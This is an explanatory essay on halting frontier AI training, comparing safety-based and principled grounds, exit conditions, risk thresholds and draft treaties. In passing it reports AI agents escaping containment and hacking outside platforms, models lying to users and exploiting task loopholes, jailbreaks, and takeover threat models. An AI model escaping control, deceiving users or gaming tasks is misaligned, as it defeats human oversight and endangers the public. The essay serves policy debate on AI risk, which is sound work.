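# Grounds for halting frontier AI training: until it is safe, or on principle

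## What does it mean to halt frontier AI training, and on what grounds could one do it?

Frontier AI training means building AI models at least as capable as the strongest existing ones. Few companies can afford it. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, some heads of those companies have argued for slowing or stopping it, for different reasons. The most common is doubt about alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. People with this doubt fear that a superintelligence, an AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody could then stop it. Other people would object even if alignment succeeded. They think the public should have a say first, or that humans should keep running their own affairs, or that the systems may have interests of their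 own.

A halt is any stop to frontier training, whatever its length, legal form or reason. A moratorium is a halt that a group, a state or a treaty declares and presents as open to later review. The reason for a halt matters a great deal, even when two groups seem to be asking for the same thing, because safety research could in principle resolve the doubt about alignment but not an objection based on consent.

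### What a halt would stop

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions or trillions of numbers that an automated process adjusts until the model does well at the tasks its developers set. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) defines the final training run as "the one that produces the model with a name". This run includes pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of data, and post-training, in which developers refine it. According to leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on around 25,000 specialised chips for 90 to 100 days.

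Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone could use computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, though much of that served customers.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A halt that covered only final runs would allow all of that work to continue.

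Anyone drafting a halt therefore has to decide which training runs to prohibit, usually by setting a limit on compute, the total number of calculations in a run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they get more capability out of the same compute.

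Compute is a rough guide to the frontier, though. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, which produced the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26, according to figures from its chief science officer in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report of December 2026. A cap at 10^26 would have missed those models, even though Anthropic is one of the leading companies.

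### Why training, and not only release

For most products, regulators worry about harm to the buyer, so a test before sale is enough. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this reasoning fails for powerful AI. Once a model exists, somebody can steal its weights. Employees can misuse it inside the company, where the public may not know it exists. The model may also act on goals its developers never intended, during internal use or even during training. METR added that taking a model off the market ends the danger from customers, but stopping a training run doesn't remove the danger of theft, because the weights already exist.

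In September 2026, The Indian Express reported that AI agents OpenAI was still testing had broken out of containment, reached the internet and hacked outside platforms. A ban on release would not have prevented this, nor would a halt on training that began after the model was finished. Yet when the US government intervened that year, it held up a release. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, complying under protest. Such a delay leaves the trained model in the company's hands.

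A halt on training leaves every existing product on sale. Unlike a rule about release, it also keeps researchers from testing new models to find out whether they are dangerous. People who favour testing after training accept some risk that a model will be stolen or escape in return for that knowledge. Those who want training itself to stop think the risk is too high, or expect a sufficiently capable model to fool the test.

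### Four features of a halt

Public argument about "a pause" tends to conflate four things: the halt's *ground*, *length*, *exit condition* and *burden of proof*. The ground is the reason that would justify the halt. The exit condition is the finding, event or date that would end it. The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and what happens if nobody does.

The best-known call for a halt shows how easily these are confused. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its more than 30,000 signatories called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They also wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that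 the effects will be good and the risks manageable, which places the burden of proof on developers.

But the only end point in the letter was a date. If six months had passed without anyone becoming confident, the ground for the pause would have been as strong as ever, yet the pause could still have lapsed. The Future of Life Institute more or less conceded this in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), writing that the safeguards it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that a pause would channel political will.

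The signatories also asked whether we should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". A perfect safety test would not address these concerns, so the letter gave two different grounds for the same six-month pause. The letter did not produce a pause. By July 2026 the cost of the most expensive training run had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, according to estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

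Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, refused to sign because he thought the letter's demands were too weak. In his reply, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (TIME, 29 March 2023), he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that states should cap the compute anyone may use, lower the cap as algorithms improve, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

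Yudkowsky's opposition to frontier AI training rests mainly on safety rather than principle. He wrote that humanity could "in principle" survive creating something much smarter than itself, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights. He thought the necessary work could well take thirty years or more, at least half of the sixty-odd years the field had needed to reach the AI of 2023, and that there would be no second chance if the first attempt failed. In an aside, he raised a separate moral worry that developers might unknowingly create conscious minds and then own them, but he said explicitly that the danger of extinction did not depend on this.

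### Length tells you little about the ground

A halt is *conditional* if it is justified by danger or by missing evidence of safety, so that it ends if the evidence changes enough. It is a *principled prohibition* if it is justified by a moral or political principle that would still apply to a technology known to be safe. The actual proposals don't fit the common assumption that conditional halts are short and principled ones permanent.

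Yudkowsky's moratorium has no end date but is still conditional. The same is true of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would postpone superintelligence until people learn to build it safely, potentially for decades. In *We’re Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, described a similar pause that would end once it was clear how to advance a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before developers went past that point. He found it plausible that these pauses and small steps should continue for "decades or more".

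Even a permanent ban can rest on a belief about the evidence. Stop AI (2025), a campaign group, demands that governments permanently ban AI smarter than humans. It argues in its press release that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build one. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Scientific American, reaches a similar view by citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued in 2022 that the problem of controlling such an AI has no solution.

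These are claims about what people can find out, and they might be wrong. If somebody did find a reliable way to guarantee safety, the argument for the ban would lose its premise. The ban is therefore formally conditional, but its supporters think nobody can meet the condition for lifting it. No finite set of tests could establish that a system will stay safe "forever", and if supporters would also reject every other kind of evidence, the ban is in practice the same as a principled one. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* makes the more modest argument that nobody can run the experiment in advance because the system doesn't exist yet. That reason would no longer apply once someone built it. Besides safety, Stop AI's proposal appeals to the place that human thought should always keep.

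The reverse case is a temporary halt on a principle. *We Did Not Consent*, a minor online petition of October 2025, asks for a moratorium on human-level AI until civilian oversight bodies and public processes can decide whether it should go ahead. The petition has plenty about danger in it as well, but consider the consent argument alone. If the public gave its agreement next spring, that objection would be gone by summer, although nobody had learned anything new about safety. If the public refused, a proof of safety would make no difference. (The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, another of the Future of Life Institute's letters, asks for both scientific consensus on safety and public support.)

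*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens an agreement's limits, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently. Someone who thinks people should never build AI beyond a certain level wants neither. A fixed time limit is the easiest condition to verify, but it can expire before anyone has made AI safe.

### "Conditional" in the 2023 debate

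In September 2023 the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, hosted a debate about pausing AI. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in his summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), that everyone taking part thought AI was dangerous but they could not agree on what "pause" meant.

One anonymous contributor distinguishes three kinds of pause. Under a *conditional pause*, developers continue until a model crosses a set level of risk on standard tests, then stop until they can show that the feared harm won't occur. The trigger might be a model that can do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. An *unconditional temporary pause* immediately bans models above some compute limit, regardless of test results, and lasts until other rules replace it or it breaks down. An *unconditional permanent pause*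 bans all progress towards human-level AI, including research into chips and algorithms as well as training runs.

The labels are useful but can mislead, because they classify a pause by its trigger and length, not by the grounds for it. "Conditional" here describes what starts the pause. The Future of Life Institute's six-month pause is therefore classed as unconditional and temporary, and Yudkowsky's moratorium as unconditional with no end date. But both proposals rest at least partly on grounds that are conditional in the sense that matters for ending a halt, since better evidence could remove the reason for it.

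David Manheim, who argued in the debate for a pause leading to regulation, concluded that the vast majority of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. He thought most of those pessimistic about alignment were open to evidence that specific systems are safe. He may well be right about the participants, but they were mostly forecasters and specialists in catastrophic risk, a group unlikely to raise objections about consent or the dignity of work.

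### Evidence of danger, and no evidence of safety

Someone who wants a conditional halt may point to evidence of danger or to a lack of evidence of safety. People often give both reasons together, but different findings would overturn each one.

OpenAI's escaped agents are evidence of danger. A developer answering an argument for a halt based on them has to address that finding. It could show that investigators misread what happened, or find the cause, fix it and show that the fix holds in stronger models. If nobody had noticed the agents' behaviour, nobody could have made this argument. Where critics carry the burden of proof, training continues unless they present evidence of danger.

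Someone can call for a halt because evidence of safety is lacking, without pointing to an incident. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can say with any certainty how an AI would act in situations unlike its training. That argument would stand even if a developer could explain away every alarming experiment so far. Overturning it would take a method that people have good reason to trust for telling what a model will do before it is in a position to do harm. If developers carry the burden of proof, training stops when there is no evidence either way. The conditional pause from the EA Forum debate shifts the burden partway through. Evidence of danger starts the pause, and the developer must then show safety to end it.

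People who agree on everything else can still disagree about how much safety the developer must show. The Future of Life Institute asked for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", Karnofsky for negligible risk of catastrophe, and Stop AI for "absolute safety". Each implies a *risk threshold*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which training may go ahead. Stop AI's threshold is zero. Scher and colleagues don't name a number, but they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A test result that lowered the estimate to one in a million might satisfy Karnofsky but would not satisfy Stop AI.

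If a developer one day meets the safety threshold because its model passes a good enough test, anyone who argued for a halt from safety alone would have no reason left to support one. Other supporters might. Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to attract people who don't worry about misalignment at all but want to prevent, say, mass unemployment, and those people would still have their reason. It is unclear whether this is a fault in the safety argument. It could show that the demand for evidence was honest, since a person whom no result could satisfy was never really asking for evidence. Or it could mean that the safety campaigners had let whoever writes the test make the whole decision.

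## Is not knowing whether a system is safe reason enough to stop?

Someone who wants a halt only because nobody can show that the next models are safe relies on four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.
2. Nobody could undo the catastrophe afterwards.
3. Present methods cannot rule it out before the system exists.
4. If people waited, they would learn how to lower the risk, or at least how to measure it.

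Even together, these premises don't quite establish that anyone should stop. Waiting has downsides too, so anyone making this argument also has to show that halting training for a year would do more good than harm. Most of the serious disagreement is about that comparison and the fourth premise.

### The first three premises

The evidence that catastrophe is possible is mostly expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at top AI conferences in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events like this, so these numbers do little to show whether the true risk is 3% or 30%. But the premise only requires that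 catastrophe be realistically possible.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues in a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that opponents of restraint often overlook the possibility that humanity survives only by slowing down. If they grant that there are realistic cases like this, then refusing to slow down in those cases amounts to a plan to die. Opponents can still deny that such cases are realistic, but Carlsmith would then ask what evidence would change their minds, and what they would think of a halt if it did.

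Unlike most other dangers, losing control to a misaligned superintelligence would be irreversible, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Scher and colleagues list economic upheaval, war, cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the risks of advanced AI, but they think humanity could probably survive those. If we wait, we can still build the system later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its *option value*. But keeping the option open for ten years gains us nothing if we know no more at the end than we did at the start.

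To support the third premise, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers haven't solved. Despite developers' best efforts, users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. These failures are good evidence that developers lack fine control over what they build. They are weaker evidence about extinction, since a model that cheats on a coding task hasn't shown that it would try to disempower anyone, but the premise is only that nobody can rule extinction out.

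Amodei's position is compatible with this premise. In November 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A person can believe that safe designs exist without being able to tell whether the next model is one of them. It is hard to say what would count as proof, and Amodei's rule puts the burden of proof on those who think safe AI is impossible, which is very hard to show.

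### Does safety research need the frontier to move?

The fourth premise, that waiting improves knowledge, is the most contested. In the EA Forum's 2023 debate, one opponent of a pause argued that it would damage alignment research. Engineers get complicated systems right by building them, watching them fail and fixing them, and a pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. The opponent cited the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and, they argued, produced theory that helped little and sometimes misled.

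The objection had more force in 2023. A halt today would leave researchers with far stronger models, some of which have misbehaved in ways worth studying. Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" in a September 2026 essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Amodei opposes a halt and his company sells frontier models, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate what researchers could learn from existing ones, though he does have a motive to think alignment is solvable.

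In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a subtler version of the objection. He expects safety research to make moderate progress until human-level AI exists. Progress would then be very fast for some weeks or months, because researchers could probe the real system and use it to help with the work. It would slow down as they ran out of easy fixes. If so, a month's pause just after the system exists is worth more than a month's pause before. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and slow down once it exists.

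This pattern is plausible, but he assumes it rather than measuring it. His pause also falls after training and before deployment, when METR thinks a powerful model can already be stolen, be misused or act on its own. The most productive safety research would therefore take place when the developer already has the dangerous system. Whether the research is worth that risk depends on how well developers can contain a model, and OpenAI's agents escaped containment in 2026.

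What people do with the time also matters. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, so his version of restraint has to leave enough computing power for that work. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares think that even today's geniuses aren't clever enough for the problem and that people should enhance human intelligence first, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. The fourth premise therefore looks fairly secure for the next few years of research on existing models, but it is much less secure for the decades after that.

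### Precaution and off ramps

Critics of precaution say that uncertainty never goes away, so a rule against uncertain technologies would forbid every technology. Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues answered this criticism for gene drives in *Technology Governance* (2016). Gene drives are genetic modifications that offspring inherit more often than chance would predict, so they spread through wild populations and could in principle alter or wipe out a whole species.

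Any precautionary position can be broken into three parts: a preliminary reason to suspect harm, a preliminary reason to think the effects uncertain, and a measure that these reasons trigger. A position can be mild or severe, depending on how much suspicion triggers the measure and how drastic the measure is. Only a version that any uncertainty at all can trigger would forbid everything.

Kaebnick and several co-authors served on a US National Academies committee that recommended continuing gene drive research under constraints. Researchers would consult the public, assess the ecological risks and test in phases, writing down beforehand what evidence they would need to move from one phase to the next. The constraints would almost certainly stop some releases. Kaebnick and colleagues describe a route with "checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades", and they count general moratoria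 as barricades.

So supporters of an AI halt can't simply claim them as allies. But while researchers can study a gene drive in a sealed laboratory for years before anyone releases it, a frontier AI training run itself produces the dangerous system, so the last safe point to stop may come before the run begins. If no developer can pass the checkpoint then, the result is a general halt, even if nobody set out to impose one.

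Carlsmith favours something like this, with restraint applying again at each new level of capability and standards that a developer could realistically meet. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers solve alignment before the race resumes.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want milder measures. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they argue that the US should prepare now to slow the automation of AI research in case it proves dangerous, with policies that would do little harm if it doesn't. In a sequel written with colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they propose setting danger thresholds in advance. If AI research crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work.

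Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks it is already time to stop. According to the blogger thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. He agrees with Fist and Khan that uncertainty can justify restraint, but disagrees with them about whether the evidence available in 2026 warrants a stop.

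### A worked example

A small model with **invented numbers** makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Suppose that going ahead today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of halted training cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, so that after *n* years it is 10% × 0.8ⁿ. Each year of delay also does harm, because people die of things that safe AI would have prevented. Suppose people judge a year of that harm to be as bad as 0.5 percentage points of catastrophe risk.

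| Year of the halt | Risk left at the end | Risk removed that year | Cost of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 2.00 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 6.4% | 1.60 points | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 5.1% | 1.28 points | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 4.1% | 1.02 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 3.3% | 0.82 points | 0.5 points |
| 6 | 2.6% | 0.66 points | 0.5 points |
| 7 | 2.1% | 0.52 points | 0.5 points |
| 8 | 1.7% | 0.42 points | 0.5 points |

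Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces risk by more than the loss from delay. The seventh year is the last that meets this condition, and only narrowly, so the halt ends after 7 years with about 2.1% risk left. By then it has removed 7.9 points of risk, and the loss from delay is 3.5 points, for a net gain of 4.4.

Waiting is worthwhile while a fifth of the remaining risk is more than 0.5 percentage points, so while the risk is above 2.5%. That threshold follows from the harm of delay and the speed of research; nobody chose it as a tolerable chance of catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two factors, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

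If the risk today were 1%, the first year would lower it by only 0.2 percentage points, and there would be no case for a halt. Carlsmith similarly criticizes campaigners who would halt AI even at a risk of 1% or less, or who demand something like a formal proof of safety, without asking how fast research is lowering the risk.

Now suppose that research doesn't reduce the risk. It stays at 10% however long people wait, and each year of waiting still means a loss of half a point. A temporary halt would therefore achieve nothing, and the choice is between going ahead and never building the system. Someone who simply added up the losses would go ahead, because after twenty years the loss from doing without the technology would pass 10 points. Someone who thinks nobody may take a one-in-ten chance with everyone's life would never build it.

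People in this second case know as little about safety as they did at the start of the first, so ignorance alone can't justify waiting. There must also be a prospect of learning more. In practice nobody knows beforehand how well the research will go, and a halt of a few years might be worthwhile partly to find out.

Bostrom's models give much the same result. When safety progress is very slow, an early launch is generally better because waiting would make the system little safer. But if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

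The third version uses the original numbers and adds a rule that nobody may impose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe on people who have not agreed to it. The risk is still 0.12% after 20 years and falls to 0.09% after 21, so the halt lasts 21 years. The delay subtracts 10.5 points, which makes the halt slightly worse than no halt by the original calculation.

A defender of the rule would say that the original reckoning is wrong, because it treats two kinds of death as equal. Dying in a gamble that somebody else took with your life is a different wrong from dying of a disease that the gamble might have cured. (Consent can also be an objection in its own right, whatever the risk.)

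The 7-year halt and the 21-year halt rest on the same facts about AI. No experiment could show whether a 2.1% risk is low enough, so someone has to make a moral choice about the risk threshold even when safety is the only ground for the halt. Both halts are still conditional, because research brings both to an end.

With a threshold of zero, such as Stop AI's, the halt would be permanent in this model, because cutting a risk by a fifth each year never brings it to zero. Amodei, whom thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that developers can never reduce the risks to precisely zero but thinks they can make them "very small", though he doesn't say there how small. Scher and colleagues compare a 10% risk of extinction with the risks that the nuclear industry guards against, which are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.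 By that standard, 2.1% is far too high and even 0.1% looks lenient.

### What a year of delay costs

The half point a year was an invented figure, and the real one matters a great deal. Bostrom has made one of the most detailed attempts to work it out. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

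His simplest calculation counts only people alive now, who on average have about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise delivers this medicine. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, for any *x* below about 97%.

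That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he gets this formula for the best launch time:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). In the worked example, the risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, so the formula gives a wait of about five weeks. If the risk started at 50%, the wait would be about seven years. So Bostrom's approach can justify a long halt, but only when the danger is very high.

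Carlsmith thinks that a 2.5% death rate is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Bostrom's rate is probably higher because he assumes people die at a constant rate from the start, while most people alive today will die decades from now. Changing this one input, which people can check, to 0.75% turns the five weeks from Bostrom's formula into about five and a half years.

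The other disagreement is about whether future generations count as well, which they can't settle by checking facts. If future generations do count, the main downside of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts this at roughly 0.1% a year. With a yearly downside of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, the halt in the worked example would last 14 years and leave a risk of about 0.4%. He concludes that a halt is worthwhile if research removes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of risk a year. He thinks that is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

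Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a headnote to the online version, he warned that finding the best timing all things considered would require weighing other important factors too. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, still called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent.

A halt would also harm some people more than others. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so Bostrom argues that a policy that prioritizes the worst off should shorten the delay. I don't think a supporter of a halt can dismiss this argument by pointing to the size of the possible catastrophe, because people would certainly die during the halt.

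A halt wouldn't delay every benefit. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* objected in 2023 that a moratorium would delay benefits in drug development, medical diagnosis and education, but much of that benefit now comes from models that a halt wouldn't affect. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the US and China to pause frontier development for a couple of years. Semafor's columnist argues that existing capabilities are enough for years of innovation and growth if there are more data centres.

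This reduces the harm from delay but doesn't eliminate it, since existing models may never cure ageing. That harm could also grow. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a long halt is that the world might become more dangerous in the meantime, for instance if existing AI helps more people make biological weapons.

### What happens when the halt ends

The opponent of a pause in the 2023 debate also warned that AI capabilities could jump when the pause ended. If chips kept doubling in value for money every two and a half years, they would provide 16 times as much computing for the same money after a decade. Developers could then use all of that improvement at once, leaving little time to notice and fix problems. In the worked example, the 7-year halt would do more harm than good if the jump added more risk than the halt's net gain of 4.4 points.

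One reply is to let less progress build up during a halt. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would do this by monitoring chips and restricting algorithm research as well as training runs. Another is to lift the halt in steps, as Carlsmith suggests, so that a developer has to pass a check at each level and can't put ten years of hardware improvements into a single run. Together these answer most of the objection, if governments can enforce them.

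Enforcing a halt gets harder with time. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A halt would probably slow these efficiency gains, while AI that automates research could speed them up.

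Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could maintain a halt for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades. He also finds the surveillance needed to detect secret research on algorithms frightening in itself. So a threshold of 0.1% may require a longer halt than any coalition could enforce, and people who insist on that threshold need to say what they would do once developers began to evade the halt.

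### Is a ground that can lapse too weak?

Another objection is that safety is the wrong ground for a halt because evidence of safety would end it. Safety researchers are trying to produce that evidence, and each success brings the end of the halt closer. Once a company has a convincing result, it can point out that the campaigners never asked for anything else. On this view, anyone serious about stopping frontier AI should argue from a principle that no research result can overturn.

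This is partly a mistake, because a temporary reason can be as strong as a permanent one. If a council closes a bridge until engineers have inspected it, the possibility that it may reopen next month doesn't weaken drivers' reason to stay off it today. In the worked example, the case for waiting is strongest in the first year, when the risk the halt removes outweighs the harm of waiting by four to one. That is true even though everyone can calculate that the halt should end after the seventh year, because most of the danger will have gone by then.

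The objection is more convincing against a halt that ends on a fixed date, like the six-month one proposed in the 2023 letter. Brookings predicted that as the six months ran out, some people would want to extend the halt, others to lift it and others to replace it with different rules. But that is a problem with ending a halt on a fixed date, not with halting because we don't know whether a system is safe.

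A temporary halt could also end too early for political reasons. Companies that want to resume training have a strong incentive to announce that the research has succeeded, and a public that expected the halt to be temporary may accept weak evidence. Bostrom worries instead that a halt presented as brief could become a permanent ban. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because there may always be a reason to wait a little longer. Either could happen, depending on who applies the exit condition and how.

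The objection is right about one kind of opponent, someone who would oppose even a safe superintelligence because she wants people to go on running their own affairs. The halt gives her what she wants for seven years, but the safety argument then gives her no reason to ask for an eighth. If she had presented safety as her whole case, she would have to accept a technology she opposes or bring up a reason she had kept to herself.

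Carlsmith doesn't have this difficulty, because he thinks it would be a serious mistake never to develop superintelligence. The two of them could campaign for the same halt while the risk was 10%, but once the risk had fallen far enough, only he would want training to resume.

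## What evidence would end a safety-based halt, and who would judge it?

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* is about the prospect of AI systems designing their own successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, thought it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and they expected Anthropic to pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. They wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they didn't propose an answer to any of these questions.

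Later the same month, Jungpil Hahn, who teaches information systems at the National University of Singapore, criticised them for this in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. He asked what alignment research would have to achieve before training could resume, how well researchers would have to understand what happens inside a model, and which oversight institutions would have to exist. He argued that without such criteria, a pause is merely a deferral.

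Hahn describes Anthropic as calling for a worldwide pause, which is stronger than what Favaro and Clark wrote. But his criticism also applies to the option of a pause. A government deciding whether to join one will want to know how it could get out, and researchers will want to know what evidence they have to produce.

### Seven ways out of an agreement

Finke has worked through the possible exit conditions more systematically than most. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute in a training run, that some weaker states stay outside, and that no party can switch off another's chips. The parties would then comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputations. He judges exit conditions by four standards, here in his order of importance:

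1. Accuracy. The condition holds only when the risks really have fallen far enough, even if companies are trying to satisfy its letter or somebody is trying to keep the halt in place.
2. Preservation of sovereignty. Each state keeps a plausible way out in case it changes its mind about AI.
3. Verifiability. Everyone can tell whether the condition holds and trusts the evidence for it.
4. Precedent. Similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

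This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have found too intrusive. Governments that feared AI less would care more about keeping a way out, and those that expected large benefits from it would care more about accuracy, because an inaccurate condition could keep them from using a technology that had become safe.

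Finke then grades seven types of exit condition:

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
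| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later agreement specifies | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are rough. In his discussion, for instance, Finke rates the precedent for having no exit condition as low rather than medium.

Even an agreement with no exit condition could end, because under the law of treaties the parties can dissolve a treaty if they all consent. Unanimous consent would probably mean that the risk had fallen, but the parties might also keep the agreement long after the risk fell.

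A fixed time limit may expire too early. It also lets developers who are confident that nobody will renew the agreement spend its last years preparing to scale up.

An absence of incidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence. The systems in public use during a halt would be less capable than the ones the halt prevents, so a few years without incidents would provide little evidence about stronger systems. Somebody who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents on purpose. The world is also far from having no incidents. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, with 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

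A single global AI project would remove the pressure to race, but its managers would still have to decide when it was safe to train the next model. The project would also need every important state to take part, and if the condition for ending the halt named a particular state, that state could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

Of the seven conditions, only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. Finke defines preparedness as safety research together with society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. This condition is also the closest to the reason for a safety-based halt, but he says how to measure it is an open problem.

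### What earlier treaties offer, and what the drafts propose

Finke looked at nine treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets criteria for voiding the treaty entirely. Their exit terms mostly cover a single state that wants to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, had no end date, but either side could leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other parties still don't recognise that withdrawal.

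This gap makes sense for weapons, because countries that limit nuclear missiles don't expect anyone to invent a harmless one. The parties to a conditional halt on AI training do hope that research will make the training safe, so they need a kind of clause that has no example in these nine treaties.

The closest model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its signatories weren't yet sure what to restrict, so they committed to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Finke would restrict training first and set the conditions for relaxing the limits later.

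Finke's agreement would run for five years. In that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke has in mind a state outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. If no such state existed, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

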